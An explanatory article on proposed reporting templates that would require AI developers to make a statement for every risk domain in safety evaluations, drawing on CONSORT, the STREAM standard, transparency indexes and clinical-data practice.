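# Reporting templates that require a statement on every risk domain in AI evaluations

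## Silent omissions in AI safety reports and the proposed remedy

A domain-by-domain template is a proposed form for reporting on the safety testing of advanced AI models. It has a fixed list of risk domains, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. For each domain, the developer must either report a result or state that nobody ran a test, that it is withholding the result, or that the domain does not apply to the model.

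Developers publish long reports on how they tested their models, but these often do not mention some risks. If a report does not mention manipulation, for example, readers cannot tell whether anyone looked into it. The proposal responds to these gaps, called silent omissions.

### Who writes model reports, and who does the testing

A model report is a published document on an AI model's testing and risks. Developers mostly call theirs a "system card" or a "model card". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) uses "model report" as the umbrella term and counts government AI safety institutes as well as companies among the publishers. Developers cite the test results in these reports to support claims about how dangerous a model is. They also tend to write the reports in a hurry. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes aggressive commercial schedules, with in-house teams and outside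 evaluators working under intense time pressure. A risk domain missing from a report may therefore be an oversight.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists developers, third-party firms, government agencies and independent researchers as evaluators, the people or organizations that test a model for risk. It notes that they disclose information differently because their interests differ. Developers often evaluate their own models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large developers, outlines how its members bring in third parties "where appropriate", which in practice leaves developers with much of the decision about whether to involve them.

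An outside evaluator can test the public version of a model as any customer can, but it needs the developer's help to do more. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has been unusually open about what this involves. In June 2026 it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had supplied the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought (the working the model writes out before it answers), a technical set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR (2026) reports an informal understanding that this review concerned only confidentiality and intellectual property, and that METR did not change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion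 about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had published an evaluation of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, under the same review requirement.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the final text, but they could redact non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction explicitly only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also leave the exercise silently at any point before it had approved the release of non-public information. If a fifth company had joined and then left, the published report would presumably look the same.

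METR depends on developers' goodwill more than on their money. It states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though developers have given it access and tokens (credit for running the models). It also acknowledges that the need for good working relationships influenced both the design of the exercise and its judgement about which redactions to contest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) offers a partial remedy: evaluators could disclose what access they had and whether any redactions are material to their conclusions.

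### Four histories behind the same report

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a chatbot with a two-page report. The first page covers biology. Specialists asked the model 120 questions about laboratory work, and it answered 50 correctly, fewer than a group of graduate students did. The second page covers cyberattacks. An outside firm gave the model 30 break-in exercises on a practice network, and it completed four. The developer concludes that the model is safe to release. The report contains nothing about manipulation, although the model will talk to millions of people and an ability to change their minds by deceit would matter a good deal.

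The simplest explanation is that nobody tested for manipulation. The team had three weeks, spent them on biology and cyberattack, and knew of no manipulation test it trusted.

The team may also have run a test, found nothing of concern, and left the result out because it was dull. An editor short of space might cut such a result without much thought.

In a less innocent version, the model talked many volunteers out of true beliefs, and a manager struck out the paragraph before publication. Similar omissions have occurred in other industries. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Omissions also occur without a scandal. Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010) point out in *CONSORT 2010 Statement* that clinical researchers often publish analyses of outcomes they had not specified in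 advance while ignoring the ones they had.

Finally, a test may go unreported because someone barred the people who ran it from publishing, even though they wanted to. For example, an outside evaluator's contract may give the developer a veto. A bar can be justified, since some details of dangerous-capability tests would help people who want to misuse the model. It can also be imposed for bad reasons, in which case it may amount to dropping the result, with the developer's lawyers seeing it as protecting confidential information and the evaluator seeing it as suppression.

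When a safety report omits a risk domain, the right response depends on the reason, which a reader who has only the report cannot determine. If nobody ran a test, a regulator or a large customer can ask for one. If a test found nothing, there is little to do. If the developer left out a bad result, outsiders need to see it and perhaps delay using the model. If a contract or secrecy rule prevented disclosure, it may be sensible to find an independent body that can review the result in confidence.

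With a template, the developer would have to write an entry for "manipulation". If the entry were honest, readers would at least know whether a test took place and whether its result is missing.

### What a template leaves alone

A report that covers every domain can still mislead through softened wording, which describes a worrying finding too mildly. Suppose the invented report had included this sentence on manipulation: "The model showed some persuasive ability, in line with expectations." If four in ten volunteers had abandoned a true belief after ten minutes of conversation, that sentence would understate the finding.

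Medicine handles omissions and misleading wording as separate problems. In the 2010 revision of CONSORT, the best-known checklist for reports of clinical trials, Schulz and colleagues added a sub-item on changes to a trial's outcomes because authors were ignoring outcomes they had promised to report. They also reworded the item on interpretation because conclusions frequently misrepresented the results and authors ignored or played down harms. *Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry* found that one third of the psychiatry articles claiming a treatment was effective overstated the case in the conclusion of the abstract, the part that most people read.

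A template remedies omissions but does little about softened wording, although a required figure leaves less room for softening than a free sentence does. Some cases fall between omission and softening. METR reports that it sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim about a company when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. This is a kind of omission, but a form with one line per risk domain would not reveal it, because the domain would already have an entry.

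A report has breadth if every domain on the list has an entry, and depth if it describes each test well enough for an outsider to judge the result. The biology page of the invented report is shallow because it gives a score but omits which version of the model the specialists tested, whether the model could search the web, whether its safeguards were switched on, and who the graduate students were.

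Completeness and depth are separate qualities. The reporting standard of McCaslin and colleagues addresses depth, and its first version covers only benchmark tests in chemistry and biology, so a developer could satisfy every criterion and still write nothing on manipulation. A developer could also fill in every field of a template with entries such as "tested, no concern". That report would be complete but nearly worthless, and perhaps worse than one with an obvious gap, because a full form looks thorough.

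### From clinical trials to AI models

The principle behind the template is thirty years old and comes from medicine. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, so that any difference in outcomes comes from the treatment or from luck. By the early 1990s, reviewers of published trials kept finding that reports lacked basic facts about how the researchers had assigned patients. Two groups independently published proposals for reporting requirements in 1994, and Drummond Rennie suggested combining them in an editorial for the medical journal *JAMA*. The result was CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), published in August 1996 with a list of 21 items and a flow chart of patients' progress through the trial.

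A week later, the statistician Douglas Altman explained the reasoning in the *BMJ*. In *Better reporting of randomised controlled trials*, Altman (1996) wrote that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done, they should be told explicitly." His example was the word "randomised", which authors could, and often did, use without describing their procedure. Under CONSORT they would have to describe it, and if they had used an inferior one, such as putting alternate patients into alternate groups, they would have to say so. This requirement is an early form of the compulsory negative statement, in which the author has to report a weakness instead of omitting it.

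The rule had some force because journals backed it. The *BMJ* made the guideline compulsory from 1 January 1997 and asked authors to submit a completed checklist giving the manuscript page for each item. A developer that publishes a model report on its own website does not have to satisfy a journal editor.

CONSORT was revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) opens its introduction with Altman's sentence. It lists 30 items and encourages authors to acknowledge anything they did not do or did differently from the plan. One small change of wording is close in spirit to the template. The 2010 item on harms covered "all important harms" in each group of patients, while the 2025 item covers "all harms", so authors no longer decide which harms are important enough to mention.

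The parallel with CONSORT has limits. Most CONSORT items concern how researchers ran and analysed a trial, and every randomised trial has, for instance, some method of allocating patients. A list of risk domains, however, covers subjects that a developer may never have examined. The template therefore borrows CONSORT's principle rather than its contents, and "we did not look" is likely to be a much more common answer on it. CONSORT also lets authors address its items anywhere in the article. Schulz and colleagues recall that one of its forerunners tried a rigid format, which failed in a pilot with an editor and authors.

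Machine learning adopted the idea of a standard document before the idea of compulsory content. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages, which they likened to TRIPOD, a reporting guideline in medicine. Their examples were a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. They worried mainly that systems worked worse for some groups of people than for others, as when face recognition failed on darker-skinned women. The card had headings such as intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations, but Mitchell and colleagues described the sections as "not intended to be complete or exhaustive" and let authors tailor them. That flexibility was reasonable for a smile detector, but developers now use the name "model card" for reports on far more capable systems, and they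 can leave out manipulation without breaking any rule of the format.

The first standards for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities appeared in 2025. McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT as a precedent, and one of their criteria requires evaluators to say so if they did not repeat a test under altered conditions, such as different safeguards or tools. A domain-by-domain template would extend this rule from variations on a single test to entire risk domains. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada expects evaluators to increasingly use report templates, but warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming.

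Schulz and colleagues had earlier given a similar warning that a reporting guideline might lead some authors to report fictitiously what the guideline suggests rather than what they did. They advised editors to compare the article with the trial's protocol, public registers and regulators' websites. An AI developer that writes "not tested" could also be mistaken or lying, and it holds most of the records that would show this. The case for the template therefore depends on whether a compulsory negative statement makes a gap visible to people outside the company, and whether anyone can then check that the statement is true.

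## What AI model reports state and leave out today

Researchers have measured the depth of model reports more carefully than their breadth. A published standard for depth includes a scoring system, and three of the people who wrote it have applied it to reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For breadth, there are several counts of what developers disclose, but none of those described here records which of five risks each report covers: biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, automated AI research and manipulation. The counts still give a fair idea of how much developers leave out and how hard it is for outsiders to find out why.

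### How STREAM grades a report

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published the first version of STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score. It does not cover red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help from a model, or uplift studies, which compare people who use a model with people who don't. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

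| Group | Criteria | Example of what the report must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | A sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and marking | 9 | The number of questions and the method of marking |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version of the model and the safeguards active during the test |
| Model performance | 3 | A representative score with a measure of uncertainty |
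| Baseline | 5 | The scores of human experts, or a reason for having none |
| Interpretation | 5 | The results that would have changed the developer's conclusion |

Some criteria are alternatives, so which ones apply depends on the evaluation. Of the nine criteria on test construction, three apply when people graded the answers and another three when a model did. Of the criteria on baselines, three apply if the report compares the model with humans and two apply if it does not.

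Each criterion has a "minimum" and a longer list of details for full credit. A report gets 1 point if it contains the minimum and all or most of the rest, 0.5 if it contains only the minimum, and 0 otherwise. The grader scores every chemical or biological benchmark in the report this way, but can apply the interpretation criteria once to the whole set.

The invented chatbot report from the previous section would score poorly. Its biology page gave the number of questions, 120, which would earn a full point if that was the whole test. It would get no points for uncertainty or model version, because it gave neither a confidence interval nor the version. The comparison with graduate students would also fall short of the minimum, which is to state the number of participants and their qualifications.

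A developer can earn full marks for a negative statement. For example, it earns half a point for stating that it did not repeat a test under altered conditions, or a full point if it explains why. If it has no human baseline, it must give a reason, such as cost, legal constraints or weaker models already beating the experts. If its staff had no notable disagreements or uncertainties about what the results meant, it must state that too.

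Only information in the report itself counts. A benchmark's own paper may give the scores of human experts, but a model report that does not reproduce them fails the baseline criteria. McCaslin and colleagues want the evidence compiled in one place so that readers do not miss important facts scattered across documents. The rule is strict, but it means readers do not have to prove that a fact appears nowhere on a company's website.

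STREAM grades how well a report describes a test, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it fully and score well, because outsiders could then see that the test was poor. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. They also do not think a report gives enough information for independent scrutiny unless it satisfies every criterion.

### Three reports from spring 2025

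Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3 (April 2025), Anthropic's Claude 4 (May) and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (June). For most benchmarks, two of the three researchers graded independently and recorded their reasons, but only one did the first round for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three then met to settle differences, using a majority vote in a few cases. They sent the grades to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising them.

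The comparison uses 23 criteria instead of 28, and 23 matches the number that apply to a test with one marking method and a human baseline. Each criterion was given the best grade that any benchmark in any of the three reports had achieved. The best grade was "fully met" for eight criteria, "partly met" for another eight and "not met" for the remaining seven.

The score of 16 out of 23 is for a hypothetical report that combines the best parts of three real ones. Individual tests scored lower. In the o3 report, a benchmark on laboratory protocols partly or fully met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and a set of long-form questions on biological risk met 8 of 22. The best-documented benchmark in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best-documented one in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

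All three reports also included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures, but they left out different details. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the expert scores but no confidence intervals. Reed and colleagues call this "low hanging fruit" because each company could improve its reporting by copying the others.

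Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its abilities were worrying. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (On the virology test the experts had taken a harder version than the model, so that comparison flatters the model.)

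For its o3 report, OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. A reader could easily have inferred that the new model was no better at virology. After the report came out, SecureBio, the organization behind the test, recommended a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed the recommendation, and it did state which version it had used, but it did not explain how the choice might affect the scores.

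Anthropic's report included a score on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample question, outsiders could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a sequence of steps, so the score meant little to them. None of the three reports gave sample questions from its benchmarks or full details of elicitation, the prompting and tools that testers use to draw out what a model can do. None stated concretely which results would have overturned the developer's conclusion.

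Secrecy may explain part of this. The graders made some allowance for it by counting a detail as present if the developer withheld it for stated security reasons and a third party vouched for it. They also suggest that a developer could redact a pathogen's name and still publish the rest of a question, as OpenAI had done in earlier work.

These results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is. Reed and colleagues chose companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological misuse and whose reports contained enough detail to grade. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or too little about these tests for a useful comparison. The graders had also helped write the standard, although they gave reasons for each grade and acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree with some of the grades.

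The results are also old for this field and are best read as a description of good practice in spring 2025. The three companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues had the overall impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. They asked for similar studies of later releases, but theirs appears to be the only published comparison of this kind so far.

### A missing domain costs no points

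Graders apply STREAM only to the evaluations that a report presents, so an evaluation the report never mentions gets no grade.

Suppose a developer publishes two biology benchmarks, each with 20 applicable criteria. One scores 16 points and the other, which the developer described carelessly, scores 6, for an average of 11. If the developer had left out the second benchmark, the average would have risen to 16 even though the report contained less information.

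The same holds for a whole risk domain, and extending the standard to more domains would not by itself change this. McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending it to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement would be fairly straightforward. But a cybersecurity version built the same way would still grade only the tests that the developer chose to report, so it would show when a test was poorly described but not when one was missing.

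Some of McCaslin and colleagues' criteria apply only in certain circumstances, for example when a developer changed a test or noticed a problem while running it. They concede that outsiders will often be unable to tell that such a criterion applied, so failure to meet it may not affect the score. They also ask developers to describe the threats each test addresses, partly so that readers can spot gaps in the range of risks covered. This helps readers who already have a list of threats in mind, but it does not require developers to work through such a list.

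Other reporting standards cover other subjects. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* is a guide to reporting the risks of AI systems that a company uses internally. Its framework combines three risk factors with two threat vectors. The guide is separate from STREAM and covers a different document, which the law will require in some places.

### Counting silence as zero

A study of how broadly reports cover risks has to start from a list of subjects and record something for each, including those a developer ignored. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model and 248 sources from after release, most of them by outsiders. They checked each for seven social impacts: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs,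 privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

The graders gave each report a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, and 1 meant a vague mention such as "We check for X". A report got 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result and put it in context. For financial and environmental costs, where there is often no benchmark to report, they looked instead for facts such as the hardware and energy used.

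Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. The 0.77 may be too high for the reports that accompany a release, since it presumably includes results that developers published later. The study's quarterly averages work out to about 0.56 across all 186 models.

The gap between developers and outsiders is real but probably smaller than these averages suggest. A developer's report gets a zero for every subject it omits, but an outside paper usually entered the sample because a search for one of the seven subjects found it, so it would rarely get a zero on that subject. Reuel and colleagues also kept only peer-reviewed papers from that search, which favours detailed ones. In a statistical model that took account of developer, country and year, developers' reports still did worse on all seven subjects, with odds of a higher score roughly 9 to 106 times lower,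 depending on the subject. The model does not correct for the difference in how the two groups of documents entered the sample.

For release reports the zeros are informative in themselves. The table shows the average scores of four developers.

| Subject | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Sensitive content | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
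| Unequal performance | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Environmental costs | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
| Privacy | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Financial costs | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| All seven | 0.51 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.74 |

Since scores cannot be negative, an average of zero means that none of the developer's reports in the sample mentioned the subject, even vaguely. Anthropic's reports had nothing on environmental costs or labour. Meta's had nothing on labour, although they scored highest of the four developers on environmental costs. Across all developers, about 8% of release reports mentioned the labour behind the model.

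Reporting on some subjects has also declined. Four models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 for reporting on environmental costs, while 11 models released three years later averaged 0.18. The quarterly groups are small and the overall averages fluctuate, so a single quarter is weak evidence, but the fall in environmental reporting also appears within individual companies. Meta's reporting on bias has declined too, from detailed for its early language models to vague for its most recent one.

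A lack of methods can explain why a developer never reported on a subject, but it is a poor explanation for why these companies stopped, since they had already shown that they could do it. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organizations that develop models, and their answers suggest several causes. One said of environmental impact that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything." Another said the company downplayed bias in the current political climate. Others complained that most social impacts had no meaningful tests and that designing them would take a lot of time. One interviewee thought that evaluations often went ahead only if they helped sell the product, affected business figures or were legally required.

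Ten interviews are too few to show how common each motive is, and a score of zero could reflect any of them. Outsiders cannot always supply the missing information. Many test public models for bias, but they cannot work out how much a company paid its data labellers or how much energy it used in training unless the company releases the underlying facts.

The study leaves out the dangers that dominate debate about advanced AI. Reuel and colleagues looked at joint evaluation reports from bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute but excluded them because their subjects, such as biosecurity, fell outside the study's seven categories. The study's averages may not hold for those subjects. Interviewees described hate speech and similar content as a high priority because it can damage a company's reputation, and biological weapons might get the same attention for the same reason.

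### What happens when companies get a form

The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closer to testing the effect of a reporting form. It scores companies each year on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to their policies for users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 41 points across 13 companies, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

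The scores before and after the fall are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added indicators and made several others stricter to require useful disclosures. The set of companies also changed, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI among the newcomers. Most companies scored in both years lost points under the stricter criteria, from 2 for Amazon to 37 for Mistral.

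Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. A reader who saw only the 2025 disclosure could not tell that the company had published these figures before.

The rise from 37 to 58 the year before is more relevant to the template. In 2023 the team gathered what companies had already made public. In 2024 it asked them to submit reports organised around the indicators, and 14 did. Each released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Several, for example, stated for the first time that they did not use human labour to create training data. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether those companies used no such labour or preferred not to discuss it.

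This is evidence that a specific question can lead a company to make a statement it would not otherwise have made. But it is weak evidence about a compulsory form, because companies could decline to take part or leave questions unanswered. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports in 2025, and the team had to compile the other six, including those for Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Filling in the form may have made them more open, but companies that were already open may also have been more willing to fill it in.

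The questions about risk are too broad to reveal a missing domain. Five indicators cover whether the developer disclosed the risks it considered, whether it tested for risks before release and published the results, whether outsiders could repeat the tests, which outside bodies examined the model before release, and whom the developer hired to evaluate it. The developer supplies the list of risks, and manipulation and cyberattack have no separate points.

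The index covered o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, the same models whose reports Reed and colleagues had graded, and the two studies broadly agree. Wan and colleagues find that developers tend to publish a wide range of risk and capability tests but say little about how they ran them. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a company might do only the minimum that a form requires, and the form's effect would depend heavily on where that minimum is set.

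Developers may also be moving information from public documents to private ones. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined how 13 organizations publicly document the effects of their models after release. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the review covered more than 150 documents and four practices, including sharing usage information and reporting incidents. The transparency report describes uneven progress and finds that providers increasingly share information privately, a shift that new laws and voluntary commitments encourage. Private disclosure can be valuable to the body that receives it, but it doesn't fill a silent omission in the public report.

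### Separating "none" from "none found"

The study closest to the template's categories covers AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks such as browsing, buying or editing files with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The researchers tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent using public documents and correspondence with the companies, but did not test the agents.

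The coding separates three situations that other studies combine. "None found" means that the coders found no public information, "None" means that they confirmed the thing did not exist, and "Not applicable" means that the field was irrelevant to that agent. These correspond roughly to a silent omission, an entry of "not tested" and an entry of "not applicable". There is no code for a result that the company has openly withheld.

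Information was missing much more often on safety than on other topics. Staufer and colleagues found none for 227 of the index's 1,350 fields, or 17%. For the eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, they found none in 135 of 240 cases, or 56%. That share was 66% for agents that businesses use to automate their work, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. The Moonshot AI and Manus agents had information in one field each.

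The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results. Staufer and colleagues could document third-party testing for only three agents. Nine developers published capability scores for their agents but often did not publish safety evaluations of the same agents. In those cases the company had evidently run tests and written them up, so lack of time or skill does not convincingly explain the omission.

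Part of the gap arises because the index covers only information about the agent, not the underlying model. Most agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model made by another company, and that model may have its own long report. Staufer and colleagues have a good reason for not accepting that report as a substitute, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. Still, 56% is not an estimate of how much is missing from leading model developers' reports. Staufer and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft reported on safety more consistently than the others.

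What developers leave out can vary widely from one agent to another. OpenAI published a separate system card for ChatGPT Agent, with tests on subjects including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities and autonomy. For Perplexity's Comet browser, which can act without asking the user to approve each step, Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of the agent and no outside testing. HubSpot disclosed that PacketLabs had tried to break into its Breeze agents, but gave neither the method nor the results. Under a template, HubSpot would have had to add the results or mark them as withheld and explain why.

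Comet is harder to interpret, because "none found" does not show whether Perplexity ran any safety tests. To settle such cases, Staufer and colleagues wrote to the companies and gave them four weeks to correct the entries. About 23% responded in some form, and only 4 of 30 provided substantive comments. Outsiders can list what is missing, but they usually need the developer to confirm that no tests were run.

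## The form: its list of risks, permitted answers and required detail

The designer of a domain-by-domain template must decide which risks to list, which answers to permit and how much explanation to require for each answer. The AI standards and indexes described so far contain parts of such a form. Other parts come mainly from health records, clinical trials and corporate sustainability reporting, where people have long had to record why information is missing.

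### Who writes the list

Requiring a developer to report on every domain it assessed has a very different effect from requiring it to report on every domain on a set list. Under the first rule, the form for the invented chatbot has two rows, biology and cyberattack, and is complete once the developer has filled them in. Under the second, with a list that also includes loss of control, automated AI research and manipulation, the form has five rows, and the developer must also account for the three domains it did not assess.

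Under the assessed-domains rule, a competitor that tested all five domains would also file a complete form, so completeness would not distinguish the two companies. As with STREAM's scores, a developer would lose nothing by leaving out a test.

Submissions of clinical trial data follow a version of the assessed-domains rule. CDISC, a consortium that sets data standards for medical research, sorts trial data into "domains" such as vital signs and laboratory tests. Under its 2004 *SDTM 3.1 Implementation Guide*, a drug company submits only the domains for which it collected data. A gap is less likely to go unnoticed there than in a model report, because what the company submits depends on the trial's protocol, a plan written in advance. The guide also directs companies to discuss the content of a submission with the regulator beforehand. Readers of a model report usually have no such plan or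 discussion to rely on.

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which writes standards for sustainability reports, combines the two rules. Under GRI (2021), each company decides which topics are "material", meaning its most significant effects on the economy, the environment and people. For some industries, GRI also publishes a list of likely topics. A company in one of those industries has to review the list, name every topic on it that it judged not to be material, and explain why.

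This duty applies only where GRI has written a list for the industry. In other industries, a company doesn't have to mention a topic it never considered.

The closest AI equivalent among these documents is METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), sample text for a hypothetical developer's safety policy. It draws mainly on a European code of practice, and METR notes that it does not necessarily reflect METR's own view of a good framework. The hypothetical developer always analyses four risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. It also reviews a wider range of risks, selects some for analysis, and states in its model cards which ones it considered and why it included or excluded each.

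This is close to a template for the four fixed risks. For other risks, the developer explains why it excluded a risk only if it had considered that risk, so one that nobody raised would not appear.

A list from outside also has drawbacks, because the people who write it do not know each model and may be slow to add a danger that a developer's own staff noticed months ago. It is probably best for an outside body to set a minimum list and for developers to add to it. That body should not consist only of developers, who would have a reason to leave out the domains they test badly.

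### How much one row should cover

Even a fixed list can hide a gap if its rows are too broad. Suppose each of the 30 break-in exercises in the invented report involved one computer with one planted weakness that an expert could exploit in less than an hour. A form with a single row for "cyberattack" would show a result of 4 out of 30, and most readers would assume the developer had covered the domain.

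The entry is true, but readers can't tell from it that nobody checked whether the model could attack an organisation's network on its own. To do that, the model would have to find a way in, steal passwords, move from one computer to the next and avoid detection, perhaps for days.

The exercise score is a poor substitute for the missing test, even for a much stronger model. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, each about as hard as one exercise, and success at one step does not affect the others. A model that gets one try at each step and succeeds with probability *p* completes the attack with probability *p*¹⁰, which is about 0.1% if *p* is 0.5.

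If the model gets three independent tries at each step, its chance of passing a step rises to 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875, and its chance of completing the attack rises to 0.875¹⁰, or about 26%. A score of 50% on the exercises could therefore mean near-certain failure or success in about one attack out of four, depending on whether a failed attempt raises the alarm, which the exercises do not measure.

METR's sample framework makes a similar substitution, though with harder exercises. It defines a dangerous level of cyber ability as the ability to carry out damaging attacks autonomously, at roughly the cost of hiring human experts or less. The test is whether the model can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. These are much closer to a real attack than one-hour exercises, but a model could still pass or fail them without anyone having tested it on a network.

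Other broad headings have the same problem. METR's heading "CBRN" covers four kinds of weapon, but the danger level below it covers only chemical and biological ones. The framework openly excludes radiological weapons on the grounds that they would probably kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons on the grounds that attackers would struggle to obtain the material. A form with a biology score in a single "CBRN" row would omit these reasons.

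Under "loss of control", the framework has separate danger levels for AI research and for sabotage of the developer's own safety work, because a model may be good at one and not the other. A template should give each its own row for the same reason.

A reasonable rule is to split a row when a developer could fill it honestly by reporting one test while leaving a different danger unexamined. For cyberattack, this suggests sub-rows for single exercises, finding unknown flaws in real software, and attacks on whole networks. Template designers should apply the rule with some restraint, since almost any domain can be divided further, and a developer faced with 100 rows would probably fill many of them with stock phrases.

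CDISC has a way to limit the extra work. If a clinic skips a patient's entire electrocardiogram, the company records one line with the code "EGALL", marked "NOT DONE", instead of a line for each measurement. If the clinic did the electrocardiogram but missed the heart rate, the company marks only the heart rate line "NOT DONE". A template could work the same way. A developer that ran no cyber tests would write "not tested" once for the whole domain, while a result would count only for its own sub-row.

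Developers may also want to test in stages, for instance by skipping an expensive network test if the model fails easy exercises. Medical questionnaires routinely skip questions based on earlier answers. Slides from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describe one in which cancer patients first report how often a symptom occurs. They rate its severity only if it occurs at all, and its interference with daily life only if they report some severity.

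The FDA wanted companies to submit a record even for skipped questions, marked "NOT DONE" with the reason "LOGICALLY SKIPPED ITEM". The blog post *Logically Skipped Items in SDTM-QS* (2019) objected that this would mean recording that men had skipped a question about pregnancy.

The objection is weaker for AI tests than for pregnancy, where nobody needs the explanation. The developer chose the cut-off for skipping the network test, perhaps five exercises out of 30, and outsiders may think it too high. The row should therefore stay on the form, marked "not tested", with the cut-off given as the reason.

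### Risks that are not on the list

The last row of the template should be for other risks. The developer would name any further domain that it tested or seriously considered, or write "none". GRI similarly requires companies to report how they manage topics that they regard as material but that its standards do not cover, such as freedom of speech.

An extra row gives staff who have thought of a new danger a place to record it, though it cannot make a developer think of one. The people who wrote the list can look through these rows for domains to add.

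The list of risks will need regular revision, probably at least as often as the FDA's technical guide for trial data. The FDA plans to update that guide every March and October, or sooner if something important comes up, and keeps a history of the changes. GRI gives each standard an effective date, after which companies that publish information have to use it.

Every completed template should carry the version number of its list of risks. Otherwise, a reader who finds no row for sabotage in an old report cannot tell whether the developer deleted the row or the list did not yet include it. Old versions of a list also tend to remain in circulation. HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health records, has a list of 15 codes for missing data, but a page in its collection of extensions still shows a shorter list of eight that lacks "not performed" and "asked but declined".

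### Why a blank is not an answer

The template allows no empty rows, because a blank can mean more than one thing. For yes-or-no questions, CDISC's guide tells companies to record the "no" as well as the "yes", so that nobody has to guess whether a blank means "no" or a missing value. QMUL (Queen Mary University of London) tells staff who fill in trial forms to leave no blanks and to write phrases such as "test not done". It warns them against "not available", which could mean that nobody did the test, somebody lost the result, or somebody has it and will not share it.

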